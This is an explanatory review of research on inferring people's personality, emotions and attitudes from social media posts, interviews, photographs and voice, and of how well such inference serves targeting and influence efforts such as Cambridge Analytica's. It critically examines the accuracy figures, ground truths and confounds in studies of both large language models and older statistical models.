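# Machine inference of people's psychological states for targeting and influence operations

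## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Psychological inference means estimating a person's traits, feelings, attitudes or standing without asking them, using traces they leave such as posts, photographs, voice recordings or pages they have "liked". People have always done this to each other. Statistical models learned to do it from large collections of online data, and large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now do it from ordinary text. Advertisers and political campaigns want these estimates for targeting, which means choosing whom to influence, when and through what channel, and for personalisation, which means changing a message to suit its recipient. The estimates are also relevant to influence operations, which are organised and often covert efforts to change what an audience believes or does, and to what armed forces call cognitive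 warfare, which is activity meant to affect how an opponent's people perceive, think and decide.

*Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments* (Willison, March 2026), a software developer's blog post, describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 a user's last 1,000 comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, and asking for a profile. Willison does this with strangers, mainly to avoid long arguments with people who have a record of arguing in bad faith. He published his own profile because publishing a stranger's felt invasive. It gave his profession, home town and hobbies. It described him as "combative when challenged, but generally good-natured", as "genuinely alarmed" about the security of certain AI agents, and as one of the most visible voices in his field. It also attributed to him the belief that AI tools amplify skilled programmers rather than replace them.

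Willison judged the whole profile accurate, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because much of the profile repeated things he had written outright. The model also identified him by name, probably because he often links to his own site, so it could draw on training data about him, as he is well known. The description "combative but good-natured" would be hard to disprove for almost anyone who comments as much as he does. Nobody checked the strangers' profiles, which are the ones he acts on.

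### Four kinds of target

The claims in that profile are of different kinds. His temper in debate is a trait, meaning a lasting characteristic. Most research on traits uses the Big Five model: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Traits are fairly stable, though less so than people often assume. Mõttus (2022) estimates in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People* that if adults are sorted into low, medium and high thirds on a trait, about one in three will be in a different group a few years later.

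His alarm is closer to a passing state. A state may last minutes or weeks, so a fair test has to measure it at the same time as the text or recording. The test also has to specify whether the target is the emotion a person feels or the one they display. His view of AI tools is an attitude, which is always directed at something, such as a product, party, cause or country. Allegiance is also an attitude, and people sometimes have good reason to hide it. His visibility is a social position, like income, rank and influence. These depend as much on what other people have and do as on the person's own psychology. Even so, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, estimated the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates with moderate success.

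A system could use one furious post about a government to estimate the writer's mood, temperament or political loyalty. The post is decent evidence of anger that evening, weaker evidence of a hostile temperament, and weaker still of disloyalty. A profile that combines all three in fluent prose hides these differences in the strength of the evidence.

### What counts as being right

Researchers measure the accuracy of an inference by comparing it with a ground truth, another measurement that they treat as the correct answer. The choice of ground truth determines what the accuracy figure means, and it can vary within a single paper. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. It reduced each person's Likes to at most 100 numbers, then used simple regression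 models to predict the attributes of people whose data had not been used to fit them. The ground truth was a 20-item questionnaire for personality, the "Interested in" field of the user's profile for sexual orientation, and a visual judgment of the profile picture for ethnic origin. The reported accuracy for sexual orientation therefore measures agreement with what people chose to put on Facebook, and the accuracy for ethnic origin measures agreement with how someone else judged their picture.

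Self-report, what people say about themselves, is the usual standard for traits. People know things about themselves that nobody else does, but they like to look good. Acquaintances see only how a person behaves in company. Labels by strangers are cheap to collect but record only an impression. Would-be persuaders care most about later behaviour, such as a purchase or a vote, though any single act has many causes besides personality.

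These standards agree only partly. Self-reports and reports by people who know the subject well correlate at around 0.50, according to Mõttus. (A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow each other across people, on a scale from -1 to 1. At 0 there is no linear relation, and at 1 either score determines the other exactly.) Of people whose self-reports put them in the top third on a trait, an acquaintance's report would put 55% in the top third and 14% in the bottom third.

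*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) reports one of the best-known results in the field, that predictions from Facebook Likes correlated with self-report at 0.56, against 0.49 for judgements by Facebook friends. The comparison partly measured who could best reproduce a questionnaire, because models of this type learn from other people's questionnaire answers and the friends had no such training. This weakens the popular reading that a computer knows you better than your friends do. I think the paper's other finding is more interesting. For some life outcomes, the computer's judgements predicted better than people's ratings of themselves, so an estimate that disagrees with a person's self-report can still be a better predictor of what that person does.

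A model's ratings can be consistent without being accurate, because it may repeat the same mistakes. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users, with no labelled examples of the task (a zero-shot test). When they repeated the request, the ratings from different rounds correlated at between 0.73 and 0.96. The ratings correlated with the users' own questionnaires at 0.29 on average.

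### Measurement error and calibration

Some of the gap between an estimate and a questionnaire score comes from error in the questionnaire, because random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. In the 2013 study, predicted and measured openness scores correlated at 0.43, while scores from two sittings of the questionnaire correlated at only 0.50. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that Likes were roughly as informative about openness as the test itself. That is fair, but the test was a weak standard of comparison, since well-established tests taken two weeks apart correlate at close to 0.90, by Mõttus's figures.

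On the standard assumption that errors in the two sittings are independent, the model was still well short of the ceiling. Even perfect knowledge of a person's openness would correlate with scores from one sitting at about 0.71, the square root of 0.50. The model's correlation with the underlying trait would then be 0.43/0.71, or about 0.61. Corrections like this are useful for judging a method, but much less useful for deciding about a particular person, whose true score remains unknown.

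Calibration is how closely the inferred scores match the measured scores in absolute value. Peters and Matz found that both models rated users as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than the users rated themselves. Correlation does not measure this kind of bias. Adding half a point to everyone's neuroticism score leaves r unchanged, but a rule that flags everyone above a fixed score will then flag many more people. The models' errors were also larger for men than for women on several traits, even though the models ranked men against other men about as well as women against other women.

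A model's confidence also needs to be checked against its accuracy. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites work by Piastra and Catellani in which ChatGPT-4's stated confidence in its personality judgements was a poor guide to their accuracy. Keeping only the profiles a model is confident about may therefore not yield a more accurate set.

Average error, the other common score, can be low even for a method that guesses the middle for everyone, because most people are near the middle on most traits. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four older models fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 125 Facebook users would, first with the user's posts and then with no user text. For openness, on a five-point scale, Gemma's average error was 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4's average error with the posts was 0.50,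 but it was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open. The sample is small and newer models may well do better, but any claim of low average error should still be given little weight if it lacks a no-text control.

### A population and a person

When estimates of a trait correlate at 0.3 with the true scores, sorting people into the upper or lower half of the trait by their estimates is right for about 60% of them. This assumes that the estimates and true scores are jointly normal, which roughly means that both follow bell curves and a straight line describes the relation between them.

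Put both scores on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true score then equals r times the estimate plus √(1−r²) times an independent noise term. Plot the estimate against the noise and the cloud of people is perfectly round, so the share of people inside any wedge drawn from the centre is the wedge's angle divided by the full circle, 2π. People who are above average on both the estimate and the true score fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). People below average on both fill an identical wedge opposite. Adding the two gives:

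P(correct half) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A model places about 60% of people in the correct half at r = 0.3 and about 75% at r = 0.7, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Mõttus does a similar calculation with thirds, where chance is 33.3%. The table compares his figures with those from the formula.

| Correlation | A typical example | Correct half | Correct third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Conscientiousness and job performance | 58% | 40.5% |
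| 0.50 | Self-report and an acquaintance's report | 67% | 49.2% |
| 0.70 | Two different questionnaires for neuroticism | 75% | 58.4% |
| 0.90 | The same good test, two weeks apart | 86% | 74.3% |

Predictions from digital traces are mostly near the top of this table. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues that found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the trait, which correspond to 59% to 63% on the two-way sort.

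Weak estimates can still be valuable for targeting a large audience, even when they are close to worthless for judging one person in it. At r = 0.25, picking people from the top third of the predictor raises the share who are in the top third of the outcome from 33.3% to 43.6%, which would be a useful gain for an advertiser paying for a million views. A stricter cut-off helps a little more. Of people in the top 5% of the predictor, 43.5% are in the top quarter of the outcome, against 25% by chance. But that cut-off finds fewer than one in eleven of the people in the top quarter, and most of the people it picks are outside it.

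Percentages can be misread in the same way. Kosinski and colleagues reported that their model distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases. This means that, given one man from each group, the model ranked the pair correctly 88% of the time. The share of men it would label gay who are in fact gay could be very different from 88%, because gay men made up only 4.3% of the men in the sample.

### From inference to influence

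An accurate profile is not enough to change someone's mind. Someone has to collect the data, infer the trait, choose whom to target, tailor a message, and deliver it to those people, and then the message has to change what they do. Each step can fail by itself. The traits may be right but irrelevant to the decision at hand, or the targets may never see a well-made message. Success at an early step is therefore poor evidence that the message changed behavior, and the most famous case in the field centered on confusing the two.

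The 2013 Likes study showed that the inference was possible and warned that companies and governments could use it without people noticing. In 2014 the British political consultancy SCL, better known by its brand Cambridge Analytica, contracted with a company set up by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist. Kogan's app collected data from its users and their Facebook friends, and his company supplied personality estimates for about 30 million American voters. When the story broke in 2018, many people concluded that psychological profiling had helped to elect Donald Trump.

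The data collection clearly worked, affecting up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate, but the accuracy of the inference is more doubtful. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, examined seized servers and internal messages. It found that the firm used widely available algorithms, that some of its own staff were sceptical, and that its models' accuracy on new people was "likely much lower" than on the people used to build them. Hersh (2018) told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* that campaign models predicting which voters are black or Hispanic, a much easier task, are wrong 25–30% of the time.

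Hersh, a political scientist who studies campaign data, thought the later steps were even weaker. The firm defined persuadable voters as likely voters whose choice it didn't know, which has little to do with who is open to persuasion. Voters who receive an appeal meant for another group tend to punish the candidate, and the effects of persuasion fade quickly. As for delivery, the ICO could not establish whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data. In *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan called the project of "little to no use" for targeted Facebook ads, saying Facebook's own tools did the job better. He had as much reason to play the project down as the firm had to boast about it.

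Michal Kosinski, lead author of the 2013 study, was the main proponent of the opposing view. He never worked for the firm. Andrews (2018), in *The Science Behind Cambridge Analytica*, quotes him calling psychological targeting effective for "digital mass persuasion", a claim he based on experiments with ads for cosmetics and games. Those experiments are evidence about the method in general, not about whether this company used it successfully in an election.

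Cambridge Analytica's own evidence doesn't show that its tailored ads changed voters' views. Quartz reported on leaked documents, which it had not authenticated, about ads for a 2014 Senate race. Among voters the firm had classed as neurotic who saw an ad made for them, 34% named national security as their top issue, compared with 22% in a more general control group. But anxious people may worry more about security whatever ads they see. To measure the ad's effect, the firm would have had to randomly assign some of the voters it classed as neurotic to see a different ad or none. Hersh knew of no such experiment that either Cambridge Analytica or Facebook had made public.

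## Personality from text, photographs and voice

Statistical models of the kind Cambridge Analytica used had to learn from thousands of people who supplied both their online data and their questionnaire answers before they could estimate anyone's personality. A large language model doesn't require collecting such data, because anyone can give it some text and ask for a rating. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, a 2023 study of Facebook users by Peters and Matz, drew attention to this, though its average correlation of 0.29 was lower than the 0.37 that an earlier team had reached with a model trained for the purpose. Later studies have tried newer models on diaries, interviews and more Facebook posts. Their results range from slightly below zero to above 0.7, and differences in the texts and questionnaires explain at least as much of that range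 as differences in the models.

In the Big Five model, extraverts are talkative and energetic, conscientious people are organised and dependable, and agreeable people are trusting and considerate. People high in neuroticism worry and get upset easily, and people high in openness are curious and imaginative. Psychologists often cite the lexical hypothesis to justify using language to study these traits. It holds that everyday language has words for the important differences between people.

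That hypothesis explains why a language has words for personality. Inferring someone's personality from their own words requires a further assumption, that people's habits show in what they talk about and how. Someone who worries a lot, for example, may keep returning to what might go wrong. This is plausible, but any one text should reveal only a limited amount about a trait. Schreiber, a psychologist in Zurich, points out that research on life stories gives no particular reason to expect large correlations between the story someone tells and their traits.

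### Diaries, posts and interviews

The most favourable result comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They used recordings from more than 160 people, who had either said aloud whatever was on their minds or kept short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models, with no training on the task, answered personality questions as each speaker would. The models' scores matched the speakers' self-reports about as well as ratings by friends and family usually do, or better, and the average across models matched most closely. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

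*Say what’s on your mind*, the University of Michigan's press release for the study, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. The study did not test the models against friends or family, as the release later acknowledges. The benchmark came from separate research on different people, so the result supports a looser claim that the models' agreement with self-reports is in the same range as an acquaintance's.

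Facebook posts gave much weaker results. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) used two years of posts from 1,214 Italian users, mostly women and mostly aged 18 to 25. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each year of each person's posts ten times. Correlations between the averaged ratings and self-reports ranged from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. The paper's more prominent range, 0.18 to 0.31, is corrected for error in the questionnaire.

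Marengo and colleagues also report that the ratings were more accurate than random guessing. On a seven-point scale, the average error for openness was 0.98 points, against 1.90 for guesses spread evenly between 1 and 7. Random guessing is a very weak baseline, because answering 4 for everyone would do at least as well.

The weakest results come from interviews. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, on interview transcripts from 518 American adults. The participants had talked about the previous day and then about stressful or positive experiences, and their transcripts averaged nearly 3,000 words. The model's zero-shot personality ratings were almost unrelated to the speakers' ratings of themselves. Having the model reason about the speaker's language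 before scoring made little difference.

The table shows the correlations with self-report, without correction for questionnaire error.

| Trait | Facebook posts, GPT-4 (Peters and Matz) | Facebook posts, two models averaged (Marengo and colleagues) | Interviews, GPT-5 mini (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Extraversion | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
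| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Neuroticism | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.03 |

### Why the results differ

The questionnaires explain part of the gap. Peters and Matz had 100 answers from each user. The Italian study and the interview study each had ten, or two per trait. Two questions measure a trait poorly, which lowers its correlations with other measures. Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate of reliability based on how well the answers to a scale's questions agree, was only 0.32 for agreeableness in the Italian sample. Dividing the raw correlation of 0.14 by the square root of 0.32 gives roughly the corrected figure of 0.24. Alpha probably understates the reliability of very short questionnaires, since their designers often deliberately choose two different questions for each trait. Even so, most of the corrected Italian figures are below Peters and Matz's uncorrected ones, so the questionnaires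 can't explain the whole gap.

The timing of the self-reports used for comparison also matters. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) reused the diary sample from the Wright study to look for problem traits, such as hostility and a tendency to negative emotion. Each of 108 people had recorded about fifteen one-minute entries on the most significant event of the day. The average score from six models correlated at 0.42 with what participants reported about themselves each evening, and at 0.28 with a questionnaire they had filled in at the start of the study.

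Diary entries and evening reports describe the same days, so a bad fortnight affects both. Some of the higher figure may reflect how people were during those two weeks rather than how they usually are. The sample probably also raised the figure, because the researchers recruited it to balance people who had received mental health treatment with people who had not, and correlations tend to be higher when people differ more.

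A single interview has the opposite weakness, because it can reflect an unusual week. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same interviews, describes a participant who had just had a week full of recruitment events and group activities. The model rated this person's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, while the participant's own answers gave 2.0. Fifteen diary entries spread over two weeks would have averaged out some of this effect.

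More text improves accuracy only up to a point. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4.1 mini could infer almost nothing from the first 100 words of an interview. The first 1,000 words gave higher correlations than the full transcript, but the highest was only about 0.22. Peters and Matz likewise found that accuracy neared its maximum well before the models were given all 200 status updates.

It also matters whether people are writing for an audience. A stream of thought is more private than a Facebook post. *Let me read your mind* (Holleran and Mehl, 2008), in which nine strangers rated the personalities of 90 people from stream-of-thought texts, called this material "highly private information". Ringwald and colleagues found that, even with diaries, the models' scores for antagonism (hostile or callous behaviour) reflected less impulsive and less narcissistic people than the self-reports did. They suggest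 that people don't mention this kind of behaviour when talking freely about their day but will admit to it when asked.

In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found that questions designed to draw out a particular trait produced more relevant material than generic writing questions, and scores closer to self-report. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, which describes a chatbot that interviews job applicants, adds that short answers with little context limit accuracy. A covert profiler usually can't choose the questions and has to work with whatever people have posted, so the Facebook figures are a better guide to covert profiling than the diary figures.

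None of this fully explains the interview result. The transcripts were long and the questions resembled the diary question, yet the correlation for extraversion, the trait Marengo and colleagues found easiest to infer, was slightly negative. In the 2025 paper, every model's guesses at how people would answer "is outgoing, sociable" correlated negatively with their actual answers. Zhu and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the type of narrative. The way they assembled their sample may also have contributed, and it matters even more for their most striking result.

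### What the fine-tuned model may have learned

After the zero-shot test, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini by training it further on interviews paired with the speakers' questionnaire scores. They did this twice, each time training it on 80% of the participants and testing it on the remaining 20%, about 104 people. The model's predictions correlated with self-reported conscientiousness at 0.69 in one run and 0.72 in the other, and with self-reported agreeableness at 0.63 in both.

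These figures are surprisingly high. Two different questionnaires for the same trait may correlate at only about 0.70, by Mõttus's figures. Here the model's estimates, based on a person's accounts of the previous day and of a frightening event, correlated just as strongly with a two-question scale. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 104 people the 95% confidence interval around 0.718 runs from about 0.61 to 0.80. Fine-tuning helps in other studies, including that of Chawota and colleagues, but the gain Peters and Matz describe, from 0.29 to 0.37, is far smaller than a jump from 0.16 to 0.72.

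The model may have learned to recognise which group a speaker belonged to. The full pool of 555 people came from five earlier studies: 103 firefighters, 61 patients with multiple sclerosis, 254 adults recruited after an injury or traumatic event, 84 first-year students and 53 adults from the community. Each study had its own interview questions. A model could tell a firefighter's transcript from a student's without any insight into personality. If the groups had different average scores, either because they really differed or because the studies recorded the questionnaire differently, a model could do well by identifying the group and predicting its average.

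A model that predicts only group averages reaches a correlation equal to the square root of the share of variance that lies between groups. To reach 0.718 this way, about 52% of the variance in conscientiousness would have to lie between the five groups. It would be surprising if firefighters, patients and students differed that much. But smaller group differences could still have raised the correlation well above what a modest ability to read personality would produce alone.

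The spread of the scores is slight evidence that something like this happened, because pooling groups with different averages makes the combined scores more spread out. The table compares the standard deviations in the interview sample with human reference figures that *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* takes from Srivastava and colleagues, also on a five-point scale.

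| Trait | Spread in the interview sample | Spread in the reference sample | Fine-tuned model's correlation, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 1.13 | 0.72 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | 1.23 | 0.88 | 0.42, 0.40 |
| Extraversion | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.39, 0.17 |
| Openness | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.09, −0.14 |

The fine-tuned model predicted a trait better the larger the trait's spread was relative to the reference figure. The averages are also odd, with conscientiousness at 2.74 in the interview sample and 3.55 in the reference sample. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just five traits, the questionnaires were different, and shorter questionnaires tend to produce more widely spread scores. A trait is also legitimately easier to predict when people really do differ more on it.

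Another hint comes from a simpler method in the same paper, which converts each transcript into a list of numbers and fits a regression to them. It reached 0.58 for conscientiousness with only 82 training interviews, but 0.48 with all 414. Subtle signs of personality should take many examples to learn, whereas 82 are plenty for telling firefighters from students. Zhu and colleagues suggest the score fell because they never tuned the regression's settings for different sample sizes, and they could well be right.

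Group differences could also help explain why the zero-shot ratings did so badly. A model with no training examples has no information that one group scored its questionnaires low, so those differences act as noise and lower its correlations. Fine-tuning would supply that information, and the same differences would then raise the correlations.

Calculating the correlation separately within each group, or training on four groups and testing on the fifth, could settle the matter. Zhu and colleagues instead used a single split of the pooled sample, and they caution that the results may not carry over to any one population. Their two training runs show that the result doesn't depend much on the randomness of training, but not whether it holds within each group or in a new one. The model might work for profiling strangers from a new population if it has learned how conscientious people talk, but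 not if it has instead learned how firefighters talk.

### Agreement between models

The two models in the Italian study agreed with each other far more than with the people they rated. The correlation between their scores ranged from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion. The 2025 interview paper shows the same pattern. Agreement between its models on the five traits ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 on a similar scale, while agreement with self-reports was below 0.30 for every model.

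A second model is a useful check on the first only if the two make different mistakes. If their scores were related only through the trait, the correlation between them would equal the product of their separate correlations with it. For extraversion, the corrected correlations were 0.25 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-4o, so under that assumption the two models' scores would have correlated at about 0.07. They correlated at 0.83, so nearly all of their agreement came from something the questionnaire doesn't measure.

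Much of the agreement between models presumably came from the posts themselves. For every trait, two models' ratings based on the same year of posts agreed more closely than ratings of the same person based on two different years. If a feed is full of parties, both models will rate the user as an extravert, even if the user does other things and posts only about the parties.

Shared stereotypes can have a similar effect. Women in Peters and Matz's sample described themselves as slightly more agreeable than men did and as clearly more neurotic. Both GPT models rated the women as much more agreeable, and also as more open, conscientious and extraverted, but did not rate them differently on neuroticism. Two models that share a stereotype of women would agree about many users and be wrong about them. Sex and age can't explain the agreement in the Italian study, however, because Marengo and colleagues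 removed their influence before calculating the correlations.

Shared errors also limit what averaging can do, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from one model to the next. Combining GPT-4o and Gemini raised the uncorrected correlation for extraversion from 0.22 to 0.23. If their errors had been independent, it would have reached about 0.30. Wright and colleagues got their best results by averaging across models, so the method is worth using, but agreement among ten models is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent sources.

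The models' shared judgments may still reflect something real about a person. Marengo and colleagues suggest that the models behave like outside observers, who are often better at judging visible traits than hidden ones. On this view, the models pick up a person's public image, which a self-report partly misses. The idea is reasonable and could be tested against ratings from friends or records of later behaviour, but not by checking whether models agree, because they would agree just as well on a false image.

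Changing the ground truth can also make models look better at inferring personality than they are. When Chawota and colleagues trained models to predict how people had rated the written answers, the correlations averaged 0.83. That is a good result for automating an assessor's work, but it measures how well a model reproduces judgements of a text, and those judgements may be wrong about the writer.

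### Knowing how traits go together

One of the highest figures in this field, from *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), has little to do with assessing individuals. The study used data from 816 Chinese adults who had completed a 20-question Big Five test and nine other questionnaires, on matters such as stress, anxiety, resilience and coping. The researchers gave several language models each person's 20 answers, but no text written by the person, and had the models fill in the other nine questionnaires as that person.

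Liu and colleagues then calculated how strongly each pair of scales correlated across the real people, and did the same for the models' invented answers. Finally they compared the two sets of correlations. If anxious people in the sample tended to be less resilient, for example, the test was whether the same link appeared in the models' answers. The match was very close, with an R² above 0.88. (R² is the share of variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relation with another set accounts for.)

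This R², which was 0.91 for Gemini 2.5, compares correlations between scales, not people's scores. The distinction is easy to miss because *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* and similar papers list the R² alongside the correlations of around 0.3 from studies of individuals. If someone shuffled the models' completed questionnaires among the 816 people, so that everyone received a stranger's results, the correlations between the nine questionnaires and the R² would stay exactly the same, but accuracy about individuals would disappear.

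Liu and colleagues chose this measure because twenty answers about the Big Five can give only limited information about a person's coping style, so even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong about individuals. They wanted to find out whether models understand how traits are related, and it seems that models do. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion, finding that models were better than most laypeople and most academic experts at predicting which questionnaire answers go together.

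Every model Liu and colleagues tested also exaggerated the correlations in the human data to some degree. Plotting Gemini 2.5's correlations against the human ones gave a slope of 1.42, so a human correlation of 0.4 became roughly 0.57. They argue that this is a kind of noise removal, because real people answer carelessly and inconsistently, which weakens the correlations in human data. In support, they found that the models that exaggerated most also predicted individuals best.

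Noise probably accounts for much of the exaggeration, but not all. The human scales had an average reliability of 0.75, so the standard correction for random error would raise the correlation between two such scales by a factor of 1/0.75, or 1.33, which is less than 1.42. Restricting the human data to people who answered slowly enough to seem attentive strengthened the correlations by only 8%. The rest of the exaggeration may be closer to caricature, in which an anxious person is portrayed as anxious in every way that anxious people are supposed to be. Such a profile would be convincing because its parts are consistent, but it would be least accurate for people who don't fit the type.

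### Photographs

A model can score someone's personality from a photograph even when they have written nothing. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) obtained Big Five scores from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates. These "Photo Big 5" scores predicted the rank of a graduate's business school, their pay, their moves between jobs and their career advancement. The researchers rated the scores' predictive power as comparable to that of race, attractiveness or educational background. The scores were only weakly related to test results, so they aren't a proxy for intelligence. People also tended to work in occupations where their estimated traits are valued, and earned more when they did.

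Employers were already interested in this kind of tool. In slides on the study, Guenzel and colleagues quote a claim by HireVue, which sells video interviewing software, that its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into social intelligence and personality.

Gizmodo's *We’re Doing AI Phrenology Again* compares the study to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and notes that investigations have found commercial personality tools to be extremely unreliable. The study's algorithm comes from a 2020 paper in *Scientific Reports*. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, critics have put that paper on a list of about two dozen papers that they accuse of using machine learning to make bad science look legitimate.

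The comparison with phrenology is a fair warning, but it doesn't explain why the scores predict careers. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*, an article from the business school of two of the authors, describes several possible mechanisms. Genes and hormones may affect both the face and the personality, the way others perceive someone may reinforce certain traits, and people choose how to present themselves in photographs.

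Self-presentation seems the most likely to matter on LinkedIn, where people pick a picture for employers to see. A careful person may well take more trouble over the picture, which would then contain some information about conscientiousness, more in the clothes, lighting and grooming than in the face. But the picture may also reflect income and occupation, since a good portrait costs money and bankers and designers dress differently. Someone may also replace an old snapshot with a studio portrait because of a promotion, in which case the photograph would reflect career success that had already happened.

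Demographics are a further problem because a face shows a person's sex, approximate age and often ethnic background, all of which are related to pay for reasons that have nothing to do with personality. Statistical controls can remove only measured differences, and faces also differ in many ways that nobody has measured.

Employers can see the photograph too. If they prefer people who look dependable, looking dependable will raise a person's pay whether or not they are dependable. An algorithm that had learned only what dependable people are supposed to look like would predict careers very well, and its success would be evidence of prejudice among employers. The career data can't distinguish this from accurate inference of personality. Questionnaires from the same graduates would help, as would several photographs of each person in different clothes and settings. If a person's scores changed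 from one photograph to another, they would reflect the clothes or setting rather than personality.

Someone who wants to match a message to a trait needs to know what produces a personality score, because a high "neuroticism" score that reflects poor lighting doesn't show what would persuade the person. The cause might not seem to matter to an employer who cares only about prediction, but Guenzel and colleagues warn of statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals by the average of people who resemble them.

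### Voice

Some studies of recorded speech analyze only the words, so they provide no evidence about the voice. The people in the diary studies spoke to a camera, but Ringwald and colleagues transcribed the recordings with software and the models scored only the text, so pitch, pace, hesitation and tone of voice did not affect the results. Zhu and colleagues also worked from transcripts, and in 2025 they listed the absence of vocal tone and rhythm as a limitation of their interview tests.

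The sound of a voice might add information about personality, since people form impressions from it. It would also bring in many of the same confounds as a photograph, because a recording can carry signs of the speaker's sex, age, region and health, as well as the quality of the microphone. A fair test would be to score the same recordings with and without the sound, and check whether any improvement held among speakers of the same sex, age and accent.

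## Emotion from faces, voices and words

People use their faces and voices to show each other how they feel, so these are more natural sources for inferring emotion than for inferring personality. Affective computing, the field that builds systems to detect, interpret or simulate emotion, has long used both. But "emotion" can mean several things, and a system may be right about one and wrong about another.

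Felt emotion is what a person experiences. Displayed emotion is what their face, voice or words show. Attributed emotion is what an observer concludes from the display. A tired waiter may smile at a customer, who concludes that he is happy. Software that labels the waiter "happy" has correctly predicted the customer's conclusion but is wrong about what the waiter feels.

Most datasets contain only attributed emotion. MSP-Podcast, a collection of 151,654 clips of natural speech, has labels only from listeners, not the speakers. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, knew of only two audio collections in which speakers had rated their own emotions on numerical scales. Collections of posed faces are usually labelled with the emotion each person was told to show. In an extreme case, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates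 Vision-Language Models*, used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated on 40 emotions. The portraits don't show real people, so testing a model on them can only measure how well it matches the experts' ratings.

### Ekman, Barrett and the angry scowl

According to the basic-emotion view, which the American psychologist Paul Ekman did most to establish, a few emotions each have a typical facial expression that people everywhere share. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The typical expression of anger is furrowed brows, widened eyes and tightened lips. Proponents accept some variation around these expressions and attribute large departures to something separate from the emotion, such as a culture's rules about what to show. If the view is right, scowls should be common in anger and much rarer otherwise.

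The American psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett defends a constructionist view, in which the brain builds each episode of emotion from the situation, the state of the body, past experience and concepts learned from the surrounding culture. Episodes of anger therefore vary, and an angry person may scowl, cry or smile depending on where they are and who is watching. If this view is right, facial expressions will vary widely within one emotion, and the same expression will accompany many different states.

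Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that a person's face reliably reveals their emotion. They wanted to know whether the evidence is strong enough for those who rely on it, including software companies, courts and security agencies. They said they were not judging Ekman's theory.

Most experiments measure how often happy people smile. An observer needs to know how likely a smiling person is to be happy, which also depends on how often people smile when they are not happy and on how common happiness is.

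The review's estimate of how often people make the expected facial expression comes mainly from a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, participants made the expected expression in 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% across emotions, which is more often than chance would produce. The figure may be too low for strong emotions, because film clips shown in a laboratory seldom provoke intense anger.

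Popular accounts give higher and less consistent figures for how often people scowl when angry. Barrett puts it at about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. Northeastern University's *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives 35%, but that figure includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl.

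Nobody seems to have a good figure for how often people scowl when they are not angry. Barrett mentions that people scowl when concentrating, but gives no rate. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis did not report how often an expression appeared without the emotion, so an observer can't use them to judge how strongly a scowl indicates anger.

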